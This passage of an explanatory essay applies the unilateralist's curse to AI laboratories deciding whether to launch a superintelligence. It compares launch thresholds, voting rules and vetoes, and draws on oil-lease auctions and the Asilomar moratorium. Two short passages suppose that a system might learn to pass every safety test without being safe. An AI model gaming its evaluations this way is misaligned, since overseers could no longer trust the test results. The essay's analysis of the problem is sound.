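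In the terms used earlier, he thinks r is close to 1. Even if each of five later developers had only a 20 per cent chance of launching something disastrous, the chance that at least one did would be 67 per cent, twice the limit of one third in the first example. A genie that carried out the act and then stopped would be enough, so the AI would not need to be a sovereign. But people could not undo the act, just as they could not undo a launch.

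Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had criticised plans of this kind earlier that year in an essay on "pivotal act" intentions. His first objection is that a laboratory that intends to hack its competitors or destroy their hardware gives them good reason to fear it, which makes them less willing to cooperate on safety and more anxious to reach superintelligence first. In the example of the two distrustful laboratories, the plan raises r long before anyone has a system that could carry it out.

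Critch also disputes that a single actor must bring about an outcome the world needs. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he argues that many people and institutions could achieve the change together, which would take more coordination but carry less extreme risks. For example, a laboratory that had built an alarming system could show it to governments, which have laws and police to stop other laboratories.

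A joint project would be another way to avoid both the race and the pivotal act, and rivals would not have to agree about the facts first. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows how one machine can serve several parties with different beliefs. In its example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Sharing it equally is worth 20 to each. If the machine gives the whole cake to whoever turns out to be right, each expects a value of 27. In general, the best policies for such a machine give more weight over time to the party whose predictions come true. But the parties must know each other's beliefs, and they need a machine that reliably does what they agreed. A launch is dangerous because such a machine is hard to build.

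The curse also complicates the pivotal act. If five laboratories can each attempt one, the attempt is likely to come from whichever is most confident in its own AI and its own judgement. Two laboratories with the same plan would also be each other's targets. Yudkowsky's strongest point is that institutions may not agree on anything within two years, and a stolen copy of the leader's system could shorten that period. But a shorter period also leaves less time to make the pivotal act safe, which he writes that nobody yet knows how to do. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he instead called on governments to shut down large AI training runs everywhere.

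### Promises to pause that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take rivals' actions into account. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

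According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the change, made in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The rule of launching when r exceeds a limit leads to the same policy. A company well ahead of the others loses little by pausing, because it knows that nobody else will launch soon, while a company with a rival close behind may only be handing over the lead. The policy is weak if every leading company adopts it and two or three of them are level. None of them then has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if they all think their systems are unsafe. Each company would also judge for itself whether its lead was significant, and competition gives it a reason to decide that it wasn't.

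In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that are level with each other slow down together to the pace of safety research if racing is dangerous enough and each expects the other to slow down. If one firm is ahead and slows down, the other catches up, and then both keep the slower pace. A company that will pause only while it is clearly ahead rules out this cooperation.

Since then, company leaders have shown signs of wanting to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms.

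Their support doesn't show whether any of them would slow down if a rival kept going. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer joint restraint to a race, so a company that meant to keep racing could endorse the idea as readily as one that meant to stop. A company would give stronger evidence by slowing down while a rival was level with it, or by letting outsiders check how far its unreleased systems had advanced.

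## Raising one's own bar: what a rational launcher would infer

Pausing together requires rivals who can talk to each other, check each other's work and keep their word. A laboratory can also weaken the curse on its own, without telling anyone, by demanding a higher estimate of the launch's value before it goes ahead. This is one way to follow what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity, under which anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. It is hard to work out how large that reduction should be.

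### Judging as if everyone else has declined

Suppose a laboratory estimates that launching a superintelligence would be slightly beneficial, and four other laboratories could also launch it. The first laboratory's decision affects the outcome only if the other four hold back, so it should evaluate the launch assuming that they will.

If four others have held back, their estimates were presumably too low to justify launching. The one positive estimate is then probably the highest of five, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. The laboratory can work this out before the others announce their decisions, as long as it knows roughly how many there are and how they decide.

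A careful bidder at an auction does the same. The bidder assumes that its bid will win and offers what the object would be worth in that case, which is less than its own estimate. Economists call this bid shading. In the oil example, the company that valued the tract at $14 million should have asked what the tract was worth if four other companies' geologists had all valued it lower.

The reasoning reverses for a spoiler, an actor who can single-handedly block a project that needs everyone's cooperation. A veto matters only if everyone else wants to go ahead, so the spoiler should suppose it is the most pessimistic member of the group and give its own objections less weight.

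Laboratories that become able to launch at different times can still reason this way. The first may be the only one able to launch for a year or more. But if a later laboratory would launch the same kind of system anyway, the first laboratory's decision affects only when the launch happens. It determines whether a launch happens at all only if every later laboratory would decline.

### The best common threshold

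An actor's threshold, T, is the lowest estimate at which it will launch, which is zero under the naive rule. To find the best T, the laboratories need a prior, which is a view of how good such launches tend to be, formed before seeing any evidence. Bostrom and colleagues use a prior in which V follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so half of all possible launches are harmful. The errors in the estimates have the same spread, so a laboratory should give the prior and its estimate equal weight. If its estimate is +0.6, it should expect the launch to be worth +0.3, even before it considers its rivals.

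If N laboratories all use the same threshold, their expected payoff is

∫ V × φ(V) × (1 − Φ(T − V)^N) dV

Here φ(V) measures how common launches of value V are, and the part in brackets is the chance that at least one estimate reaches T. The best threshold makes this payoff as large as possible. Raising T by a tiny amount changes the outcome only when one laboratory's estimate is exactly at T and all the others are below it. If those launches are worth less than zero on average, T should go up, and if they are worth more, it should come down. At the best threshold they are worth exactly zero:

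∫ V × φ(V) × φ(T − V) × Φ(T − V)^(N−1) dV = 0

A decisive laboratory considering whether to launch would reach the same condition, which gives a threshold of T = 0.54 for two laboratories and T = 1 for four. In the two-laboratory case, a laboratory with an estimate of exactly 0.54 would expect a value of 0.27 on its own evidence. If it also supposes that the other laboratory's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero.

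The table shows what happens when every laboratory uses the best threshold for its group, calculated from the formula above.

| Possible launchers | Best threshold | V = −1 launched: naive rule | V = −1 launched: best threshold | V = +1 launched: naive rule | V = +1 launched: best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 97% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 99.9% | 94% |
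| 5 | 1.13 | 58% | 8% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 82% | 6% | over 99.99% | 97% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 97% | 4% | over 99.99% | 99% |

With four laboratories, the higher bar cuts the chance of a harmful launch from 50 to 9 per cent, but the chance of a good one only from 99.9 to 94 per cent. A good launch needs only one laboratory's approval, so it remains likely even when each laboratory approves less often. With five laboratories and a worse launch (V = −2), the higher bar lowers the chance of launch from 11 to 0.4 per cent.

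Under the naive rule, extra laboratories mostly add bad launches. With the best thresholds, twenty laboratories do better than five on both good and bad launches, because each new laboratory is another chance to find very strong evidence for a good launch, and every laboratory has raised its bar to allow for the extra errors. In the earlier test, where half of all launches are worth +1 and half −1, switching from the naive rule to the best thresholds raises the average payoff for twenty laboratories from 0.02 to 0.47, out of a possible 0.50.

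A laboratory gains nothing by departing alone from a shared rule of this kind if no small change to the rule would make all the laboratories better off together. Bostrom and colleagues report that Armstrong (2012) proved this in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralists Curse* for identical actors who want the same thing and cannot communicate.

In the first example of five laboratories, the one that launched had an estimate of +0.3. With a threshold of 1.13, it would have correctly held back.

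The threshold can also be expressed as a level of risk. In the earlier example, a launch had a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, every laboratory would accept up to 10 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five launched was 69 per cent. If the laboratories initially expected a risk of about 10 per cent, then under a threshold of 1.13 each launches only if its own tests indicate a risk of 3.5 per cent or less. The chance of a launch then falls to about 12 per cent. The laboratories still accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, because a laboratory whose tests indicate 3.5 per cent estimates the risk at about 10 per cent once it allows for the other four refusing.

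### When no single piece of evidence is strong

If errors in the estimates follow a bell curve, a laboratory sometimes gets an estimate so high that it should launch whatever the others think. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an online essay, uses a simpler model in which no laboratory can be that sure. Its example is a group of scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery about HIV. The essay applies a result about juries that Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) derived in *Convicting the Innocent*. When a conviction requires a unanimous jury, one juror can prevent it, just as one laboratory can cause a launch.

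Suppose each of fifteen laboratories gets an independent signal, good or bad, that is right 75 per cent of the time. A launch is equally likely to be good or bad, and launching a bad one is as serious a mistake as missing a good one. One laboratory on its own would follow its signal and be wrong 25 per cent of the time. If the launch is bad and all fifteen follow their signals, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.75^15, or 99 per cent.

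Suppose a laboratory has a good signal and assumes that each of the other fourteen will launch only if it has a good signal too. The laboratory's choice then matters only if all fourteen had bad signals. Its good signal makes a good launch three times as likely as a bad one, but each bad signal divides those odds by three. The odds that the launch is good are about 1 to 1.6 million, so the laboratory should hold back.

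But if all fifteen laboratories reason this way, none of them launches, whatever its signal. The others' restraint is then no evidence about their signals, so a laboratory with a good signal should trust it and launch. If they all do that, restraint becomes evidence again, and the argument starts over.

The circle ends if laboratories with a good signal launch only some of the time. Let x be the probability that a laboratory with a good signal launches, and assume that those with a bad signal never do. A laboratory that holds back may then have had either signal, so its restraint is only weak evidence that the launch is bad. The right x is the one at which fourteen such pieces of weak evidence exactly cancel one good signal:

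3 × ((1 − 0.75x) / (1 − 0.25x))^14 = 1

This gives x = 15 per cent. At that value, a decisive laboratory with a good signal thinks the launch is equally likely to be good or bad. It expects neither gain nor loss from launching, so it is willing to leave the choice to chance. This is the equilibrium, because no laboratory can do better given what the others do.

| Rule | Bad launch goes ahead | Good launch missed | Wrong on average |
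|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory follows its signal | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Fifteen laboratories follow their signals | 99% | almost never | 49% |
| Fifteen laboratories in equilibrium | 43% | 18% | 30% |

The rational group does much better than the naive one, but it still makes more mistakes than a single laboratory would. It also makes far more than the same fifteen laboratories would by majority vote, which would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. Adding laboratories doesn't help, because as their number grows without limit, the chance of a bad launch approaches about 42 per cent and the chance of missing a good one approaches about 19 per cent.

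The essay also considers groups that think a bad launch is worse than a missed good one. If a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a success would be good, laboratories accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. A bad launch then goes ahead 19 per cent of the time, and a good one is missed 52 per cent of the time. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad, laboratories accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. None of them launches, because a signal that is wrong a quarter of the time cannot justify a launch by itself. This is true even if all fifteen have good signals, which together would make the odds 14 million to one in favour, because no laboratory can know the others' signals without asking.

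The two models differ on whether extra laboratories help because they differ on how strong one laboratory's evidence can be. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that an estimate of +4 nearly always means the launch is good. If the distribution has fatter tails, an estimate that high is more likely to be a huge mistake, so a laboratory should give it less weight. Evidence about a superintelligence is probably limited in the same way. Even if a system got a perfect score on every safety test, the tests might have been the wrong ones, or the system might have learned to pass them without being safe.

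### Whether only irrational actors are cursed

The essay objects that people describe the curse as a problem for well-meaning groups in general, when the original result depends on each member acting on its own judgement without considering what it could infer from being decisive. It accepts that Bostrom and his co-authors' mathematics is correct, and notes that they discussed the rational alternative themselves.

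The complaint is right about the most alarming result. As the group grows, the chance that somebody launches a harmful project approaches certainty only if the members ignore what the others' restraint implies. Rational members take it into account, which keeps the chance well below certainty.

But some of the curse remains. In the example with fifteen laboratories, launching would be good half the time, yet the group launches about 62 per cent of the time. The essay calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" decision-makers. They lack each other's information, and good reasoning can only partly make up for that.

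The calculation also assumes that everyone else is rational. If four of five laboratories use the threshold of 1.13 and the fifth follows the naive rule, the chance of a launch with V = −1 is 21 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if all five were careful. Most of that 21 per cent comes from the naive laboratory. If four of the five are naive, the careful one should raise its bar to about 3.3, because naive laboratories hold back only when they think the launch is harmful. Its restraint would achieve little, since at least one of the other four would launch half the time anyway.

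Rivalry also weakens the argument. Unless a rival's launch would be worth exactly as much as its own, a laboratory cannot ignore the cases in which somebody else launches. If two laboratories each trust their own system more than the other's, each has a reason to launch first, so both may rationally lower their bars for launching.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude, on more practical grounds, that the full calculation will typically be infeasible. Even leaving aside their biases, people have limited ability to calculate, and the value of a real project is seldom given as a single number.

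Laboratories may not need to calculate the best launch threshold exactly, because the payoff changes little near it. With five laboratories and launches worth +1 or −1, the best threshold of 1.13 gives an average payoff of 0.43. A threshold of 1 gives almost the same payoff and 1.5 gives 0.41, while the naive rule of launching on any positive estimate gives 0.21. Requiring an estimate at least one typical error above zero would therefore get most of the benefit. A laboratory would still have to know the size of its typical error, and there are no past superintelligence launches from which to measure it.

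### Aumann's theorem and unequal starting views

If rational laboratories could compare their conclusions, they might not have to guess. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if rational people start from the same prior, update it correctly on their evidence, and have common knowledge of their final probabilities, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the probabilities, knows that the others know them, and so on. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such agreement would lift the curse, since nobody would be more optimistic than anyone else.

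For example, suppose laboratory A estimates the value of a launch at +0.6 and laboratory B estimates it at −0.9. Both start from a prior centred on zero and give it the same weight as each estimate, so A expects the launch to be worth +0.3 and B expects −0.45. When they tell each other these expected values, each can work out the other's estimate without seeing the data behind it. Each then expects (0 + 0.6 − 0.9) / 3, or −0.1, so neither launches.

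The theorem requires honest reports. A laboratory that wants its rivals to hold back has a reason to sound more worried than it is, and if the others know this, the reports lose their value. Making the reports common knowledge may also be difficult.

The assumption that everyone starts from the same prior is harder to defend. Suppose B thinks such launches are worth +1 on average before seeing any evidence, while A still thinks they average zero. After they have shared everything they know, A expects −0.1, but B expects (1 + 0.6 − 0.9) / 3, or about +0.23, and launches. Sharing the evidence has narrowed the gap between their estimates to a third of its original size, but they still disagree about whether to launch.

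Unequal priors also weaken the remedy that needs no communication. If A and B each assume that their own choice is decisive, and each knows the other's prior, the sceptical A should require an estimate of at least 1.37 and the optimistic B only −0.77. A must be strict because B holds back only when its evidence is quite bad, while B can be lenient because it expects a sceptic to hold back. Although A and B have each reasoned correctly from their own priors, a launch with V = −1 goes ahead 41 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for two laboratories that share the neutral prior.

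This bears directly on superintelligence, because researchers with much the same evidence give very different estimates of the risk, and some of the difference must come from their priors. The laboratory most likely to launch is then the one with the most optimistic prior, and it has no obvious reason to think it is mistaken.

A more pessimistic prior calls for a higher threshold. Five laboratories that all expect launches to be worth −1 on average should require an estimate of at least 1.62 instead of 1.13. In the example with a 10 per cent limit, laboratories that initially expected a risk of about 23 per cent would launch only if their own tests indicated a risk of about 2 per cent or less.

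### Miscounting rivals and sharing errors

Laboratories need to know how many others could launch, and they may get this wrong. The table below shows what happens when there are in fact five laboratories.

| Number that each laboratory believes in | Threshold | V = −1 launched | V = +1 launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 27% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 1% | 67% |

Underestimating the number of laboratories more than triples the risk of a harmful launch, while overestimating it means missing a third of the good ones. If a laboratory can reconsider a missed launch a year later but cannot undo a harmful one, overestimating is the safer mistake. A secret government project or a stolen copy of a model would make the true number larger than it appears, which is another reason to estimate high. The exact number matters less as it grows, since the best threshold rises only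 from 1.51 with ten laboratories to 1.84 with twenty.

Shared errors make each refusal less informative. If four rivals rely on the same safety test, their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate judgements would be. With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, the best threshold for five laboratories falls from 1.13 to about 0.81. A launch with V = −1 then goes ahead about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for independent errors and 41 per cent under the naive rule. A good launch with V = +1 goes ahead 88 per cent of the time.

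In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues say that a laboratory could include an uncertain number of rivals, different priors and shared information in its calculation, but that this would make the model far more complex.

### What people and companies do

Jury experiments give some evidence on whether people actually draw inferences from their own choice being decisive. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), volunteers in groups of three or six each received private information about a question like a defendant's guilt. Some groups decided by majority and others had to be unanimous to convict, and some could talk before they voted.

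Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of the volunteers voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. This would be foolish for someone deciding alone, but it makes sense for a juror who supposes that all the others want to convict. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had expected roughly this behavior, though their theory predicted the groups' decisions less well. Among potential launchers, it corresponds to a laboratory holding back despite a favorable signal.

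The students in the coin-jar auctions showed much less of this foresight, since the winners kept overpaying. The unanimity rule may make the point clearer than an auction does, because jurors can easily see that one vote for acquittal settles the case.

The best evidence about companies comes from auctions of oil leases. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) compares bids for American offshore leases between 1954 and 1970 with what the tracts turned out to be worth. The companies could commission seismic surveys before bidding but could not drill, so they were about equally well informed and often reached different conclusions.

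The companies bid less than they expected the tracts to be worth, and bid less aggressively where they faced more competition, as the theory of the winner's curse recommends. The data ruled out a model in which bidders ignored what winning would imply about a tract's value. Many companies seem to have allowed for the problem before the theory was written down, since all of these auctions took place before the Atlantic Richfield engineers published their account of the winner's curse in 1971.

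The companies did less well on tracts with six or fewer potential bidders, where Hendricks and colleagues found that they bid too much because they overestimated what the tracts were worth. Allowing for rivals does not correct an estimate that is too optimistic to begin with, and a laboratory that trusts its own system too much would have the same problem.

Oil companies also employed scouts to learn how many rivals they had by watching who was surveying an area. Some companies surveyed tracts they had already rejected to hide which ones they wanted, so a scout could find out who was interested in an area but not who would bid on a given tract. AI laboratories are in a similar position if they know who their competitors are but not how far each has got with unreleased systems.

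The oil companies could learn from overbidding because they bid for hundreds of leases and found out within years whether each tract held oil. A company that kept overbidding could see the losses in its accounts and bid lower at the next sale. The first laboratory to launch a superintelligence by mistake would not get another chance to decide more cautiously.

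## Deciding together: consultation, deference, votes and vetoes

However carefully a laboratory sets its own bar for launching, it still has to guess what its rivals know. The fifteen laboratories with 75 per cent accurate signals were wrong 30 per cent of the time even when they reasoned well. If they vote and follow the majority, they are wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. All of the improvement comes from combining what they already know.

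### The principle of conformity and the tallest decider

Under the principle of conformity, actors make themselves less likely to act alone by just enough to cancel the curse. Bostrom and colleagues apply it to blocking a project as well as to starting one. The test is the result the group could have expected beforehand if everyone complied, so a single bad launch does not prove that anyone broke the principle.

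The principle can be followed in more than one way. Each actor can raise their own threshold for acting, which suits actors who cannot communicate. Alternatively, the group can let one member decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule under which the tallest person able to start the project follows their own judgement and everybody else stands aside.

Letting the tallest person decide removes the group's bias towards launching because height is unrelated to optimism. The tallest person is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Any other feature unrelated to optimism would work as well. Letting the laboratory with the most computers decide might not work, because the most optimistic builders may have bought the most computers.

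If one member, say the tallest, decides for the group, a launch with V = −1 goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, however many laboratories could have made it. The expected loss is then 0.16, compared with 0.08 when five laboratories use the best common threshold, so Bostrom and colleagues are generous at V = −1 in describing the single decider's result as nearly as good. Both losses are far below the 0.58 of the naive rule. Having one decider also exposes the group to that member's biases, and Bostrom and colleagues think people would be very unlikely to accept the rule.

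### Sharing the evidence

Laboratories that trust each other could instead pool their evidence and act on the best joint estimate. If five laboratories average their estimates, a launch with V = −1 goes ahead 1.3 per cent of the time and one with V = +1 does so 98.7 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues call sharing information a first line of defence, but see several obstacles. Sharing takes time and money, and the actors may not be able to identify one another. Sometimes the decision is about whether to disclose the information at all. In one of their invented cases, scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV cannot ask outsiders whether to publish the discovery without revealing it. A laboratory with a superintelligence would have a similar problem, since the evidence that its system is safe may include how the system works, and a rival who learns that could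 become able to launch one too.

People also go on disagreeing after hearing the same facts and discussing them at length, so the group needs a rule for whose view prevails. Averaging everyone's stated estimates is risky because a member can exaggerate to get its way. In the first example of five laboratories, the estimates were −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.7 and +0.3, which average −1. If the fifth laboratory claimed an estimate of +6, the average would rise to +0.14 and the group would launch.

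A majority vote resists this kind of exaggeration. The fifth laboratory has one vote whether it claims +0.3 or +6, and the other four still vote no. The majority favours launching exactly when the median (middle) estimate is positive, and here it is −0.9.

### How many votes to require

Bostrom and colleagues propose that potential launchers should promote a majority vote among themselves, accept the result and encourage others to accept it. For five laboratories, the chance that a majority wrongly approves a launch with V = −1 is the chance that at least three of them err upwards by more than 1. Each does so with probability p = 0.16, and there are ten ways to pick three laboratories out of five, so the chance of exactly three is

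10 × p³ × (1 − p)² = 2.8 per cent

Adding the chance of four or five gives 3.1 per cent. The table compares this with the figures for other rules. The last column assumes, as before, that half of all possible launches are worth +1 and half −1, so a perfect judge would earn 0.50.

| Rule for five laboratories | V = −1 launched | V = +1 launched | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may launch (naive rule) | 58% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
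| One designated decider | 16% | 84% | 0.34 |
| Majority (three of five) | 3% | 97% | 0.47 |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 82% | 0.41 |
| Unanimity | about 0.01% | 42% | 0.21 |
| Average of all estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.49 |

A majority vote does almost as well as fully sharing estimates, although each laboratory reveals only a yes or no. It does better than the best common threshold, which yields 0.43.

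A simple majority is the best voting rule here only because the example treats a bad launch and a missed good one as equally serious. Suppose instead that a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as a success would be good, and that each of the fifteen laboratories still has a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time. A vote of eight to seven in favour makes a launch three times as likely to be good as bad, which is not enough. A vote of nine to six makes it 27 times as likely, so the group should require nine votes. It would then approve a bad launch 0.4 per cent of the time and reject a good one 5.7 per cent of the time. Without a vote, none of these laboratories would launch, because a single favourable signal also makes a launch only three times as likely to be good as bad.

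### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics behind majority voting goes back to the jury theorem, which the French philosopher and mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of each other, then a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority. As the group grows without limit, its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent.

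If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five people is right 68 per cent of the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98 per cent of the time. In a large group, the share of correct votes is usually close to 60 per cent, so the correct side nearly always wins. The effect reverses if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 people is then right about 2 per cent of the time.

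Condorcet's assumptions rarely hold exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other but does not make their judgements independent, because they still share evidence, concepts and methods. Bostrom and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if voters are right more than half the time only on average, and that it tolerates some correlation between their judgements.

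A deeper difficulty, according to the encyclopedia, is that voters who are good at judging cases in general can be bad at judging those in which something misleads them all. Their errors may be independent once the circumstances are fixed, for example when they have all heard the same witness. But if that witness lies convincingly, most of the voters will be wrong, and a bigger jury makes the wrong verdict more likely.

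Suppose the evidence about a launch is sound three times out of four, and each laboratory then judges correctly 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases the safety tests mislead everybody, and each laboratory is right only 20 per cent of the time. Overall, a single laboratory is right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of five is right 72 per cent of the time. However many laboratories vote, the majority is never right more than 75 per cent of the time. The encyclopedia therefore defends the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable but rejects the claim that very large ones are infallible. For a superintelligence, the misleading case could be a system that has learned to pass every laboratory's tests.

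### Comply in action, defy in thought

A laboratory that loses the vote may still be convinced that the launch would be good. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". The laboratory holds back, but it can keep its opinion and argue for it.

Dissent of this kind makes the vote more accurate. If two of the five laboratories adopted the opinion of a third, those three would always form a majority, and the vote would be no better than one laboratory's judgement. The chance of a launch with V = −1 would rise from 3 to 16 per cent. Laboratories therefore do best to form their views separately, vote on them, and defer to the result only when it is time to act.

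In the five-laboratory example, when V = −1 or +1, a laboratory is right 84 per cent of the time if it follows its own estimate and 97 per cent of the time if it follows the majority. A laboratory that wants only to do good therefore has a reason to follow the majority even when it disagrees. In a note to their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues draw a parallel with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is normally justified if people act better on their own reasons by following it than by judging for themselves.

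The argument is weaker when the laboratories disagree about values. If four reject a launch because they accept a risk of at most 10 per cent, and the fifth accepts up to 33 per cent, their votes give the fifth no evidence that it has made a mistake. It would need another reason to comply, such as fairness. Bostrom and colleagues say that their norms do not depend on any particular moral theory. A rule consequentialist, who judges rules by the results of their general acceptance, could treat them as true moral principles, while others could treat them as useful guidelines.

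### An imagined vote

When nobody can organise a vote, each actor could try to predict how one would go. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor should launch if and only if it judges that a majority of those able to launch would be in favour. If everyone predicts the others correctly, the result is the same as that of a real vote.

How well the norm works depends on what an actor knows about the others. If a laboratory knows only its own estimate and starts from the neutral prior used earlier, any positive estimate suggests that the launch is probably good and that most others will probably think so too. The laboratory then launches exactly when it would have under the naive rule, so the curse is as strong as before. Bostrom and colleagues expect the norm to reduce the curse even when predictions are inaccurate, provided that the most hopeful actors realise they are unusually optimistic.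 A laboratory could learn this from its rivals' public statements, or from seeing that a rival has been able to launch for a year but has not.

Suppose instead that each laboratory guesses each rival's opinion correctly 80 per cent of the time. If laboratories launch only when they are in favour and also expect a majority, the chance of a launch with V = −1 is about 20 per cent. Taken literally, the norm also requires a laboratory to launch against its own judgement when it thinks most others approve. That raises the chance to 38 per cent, because any laboratory, not only those in favour, could then launch by mistake. An imagined vote is therefore better than the naive rule but much worse than a real vote.

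### Leaving it to existing institutions

Often a group does not need to invent a procedure, because a law or custom already determines who decides. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to such institutions whenever universal deference would lift the curse. People already accept these institutions, which makes the norm comparatively easy to spread.

The institution does not need legal force. In the early 2000s, one team published its work on a genetically engineered mousepox virus that could overcome the resistance of some mice, and another assembled poliovirus from chemicals. Some people thought these studies would help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and seek outside advice on them. They used the procedure again for two studies that showed how to make bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.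 Without such an agreement, an author rejected by one journal could have kept trying others until one accepted.

Deference to national law can fail when the project affects the whole world. If five countries each let a regulator decide, the most optimistic regulator determines whether the launch goes ahead. If the regulators are as reliable as the laboratories in the basic model, the probability that at least one approves a launch with V = −1 is the same 58 per cent. An institution may also be biased, in which case deferring to it replaces the group's bias with the institution's.

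### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Microbiologists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 although no law required them to. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the story to 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene and insisted that the experiment stop. Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz gave up the project.

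Two years later another of Berg's students, John Morrow, helped to clone animal genes in bacteria, and the worry spread. In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group that included James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In a letter published in *Science* that July, the group called for a voluntary halt, which according to Time's *Doomsday* covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, and Berg recalls "widespread consternation" among his colleagues. Yet both he and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* report that everybody observed the moratorium. Even scientists who thought the danger imaginary complied in action while continuing to disagree in thought.

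In February 1975, well over a hundred scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met for three days at the Asilomar conference in California and agreed on the guidelines that ended the halt. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) names two dissenters from the final statement, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who warned against regulating risks that nobody could measure in advance. If the conference had needed everyone's consent, either of them could have blocked the guidelines.

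The case is good evidence that scientists can stop together, but poor evidence that stopping prevented harm. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg, who organised the moratorium, writes thirty years later that researchers have since carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without incident, and that those who saw no risk turned out to be right. The moratorium was a false alarm, but it lasted only about seven months and nobody had to give up the work for good.

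Restraint became harder to sustain once the research looked profitable. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. In the later race to clone the insulin gene, a team at the University of California, San Francisco breached the Asilomar guidelines.

Berg himself doubted that the model would work for later disputes such as the one over embryonic stem cells. In 1975 the scientists doing the research raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a lasting opposition could form. The later disputes involved economic self-interest and deep moral disagreement, and he thought only politics, "where majority rule prevails", might produce a compromise. The laboratories that could launch a superintelligence have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues had in 1974, and people disagree deeply about how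 much risk is acceptable.

### When every actor has a veto

Requiring everybody's agreement before an irreversible launch almost eliminates harmful launches, but it also blocks many good ones, which is the curse in reverse. The launch depends on the lowest estimate in the group, which tends to be too low. If a launch is worth +1, the lowest of five laboratories' estimates averages −0.16, and the launch goes ahead only 42 per cent of the time. It goes ahead 18 per cent of the time with ten laboratories and 3 per cent with twenty.

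Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem of spoilers with a Norse myth. The goddess Hel promised to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest judgement about the common good that the other members do not share.

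Unanimity and the naive rule have the same average payoff of 0.21 in the table because the two curses are mirror images. The remedy is mirrored too, so five spoilers should each veto only when their own estimate is below −1.13. A launch worth +1 then goes ahead 92 per cent of the time instead of 42 per cent, and a launch worth −1 goes ahead 5 per cent of the time.

However, a mistaken veto is easier to correct than a mistaken launch, because the group can vote again the next year. The table below is for five laboratories that vote once a year for three years, make new independent errors each time, and launch as soon as a vote succeeds.

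| Votes needed | V = −1 launched within three years | V = +1 launched within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 9% | over 99.9% |
| Four of five | 0.8% | 99.4% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 81% |

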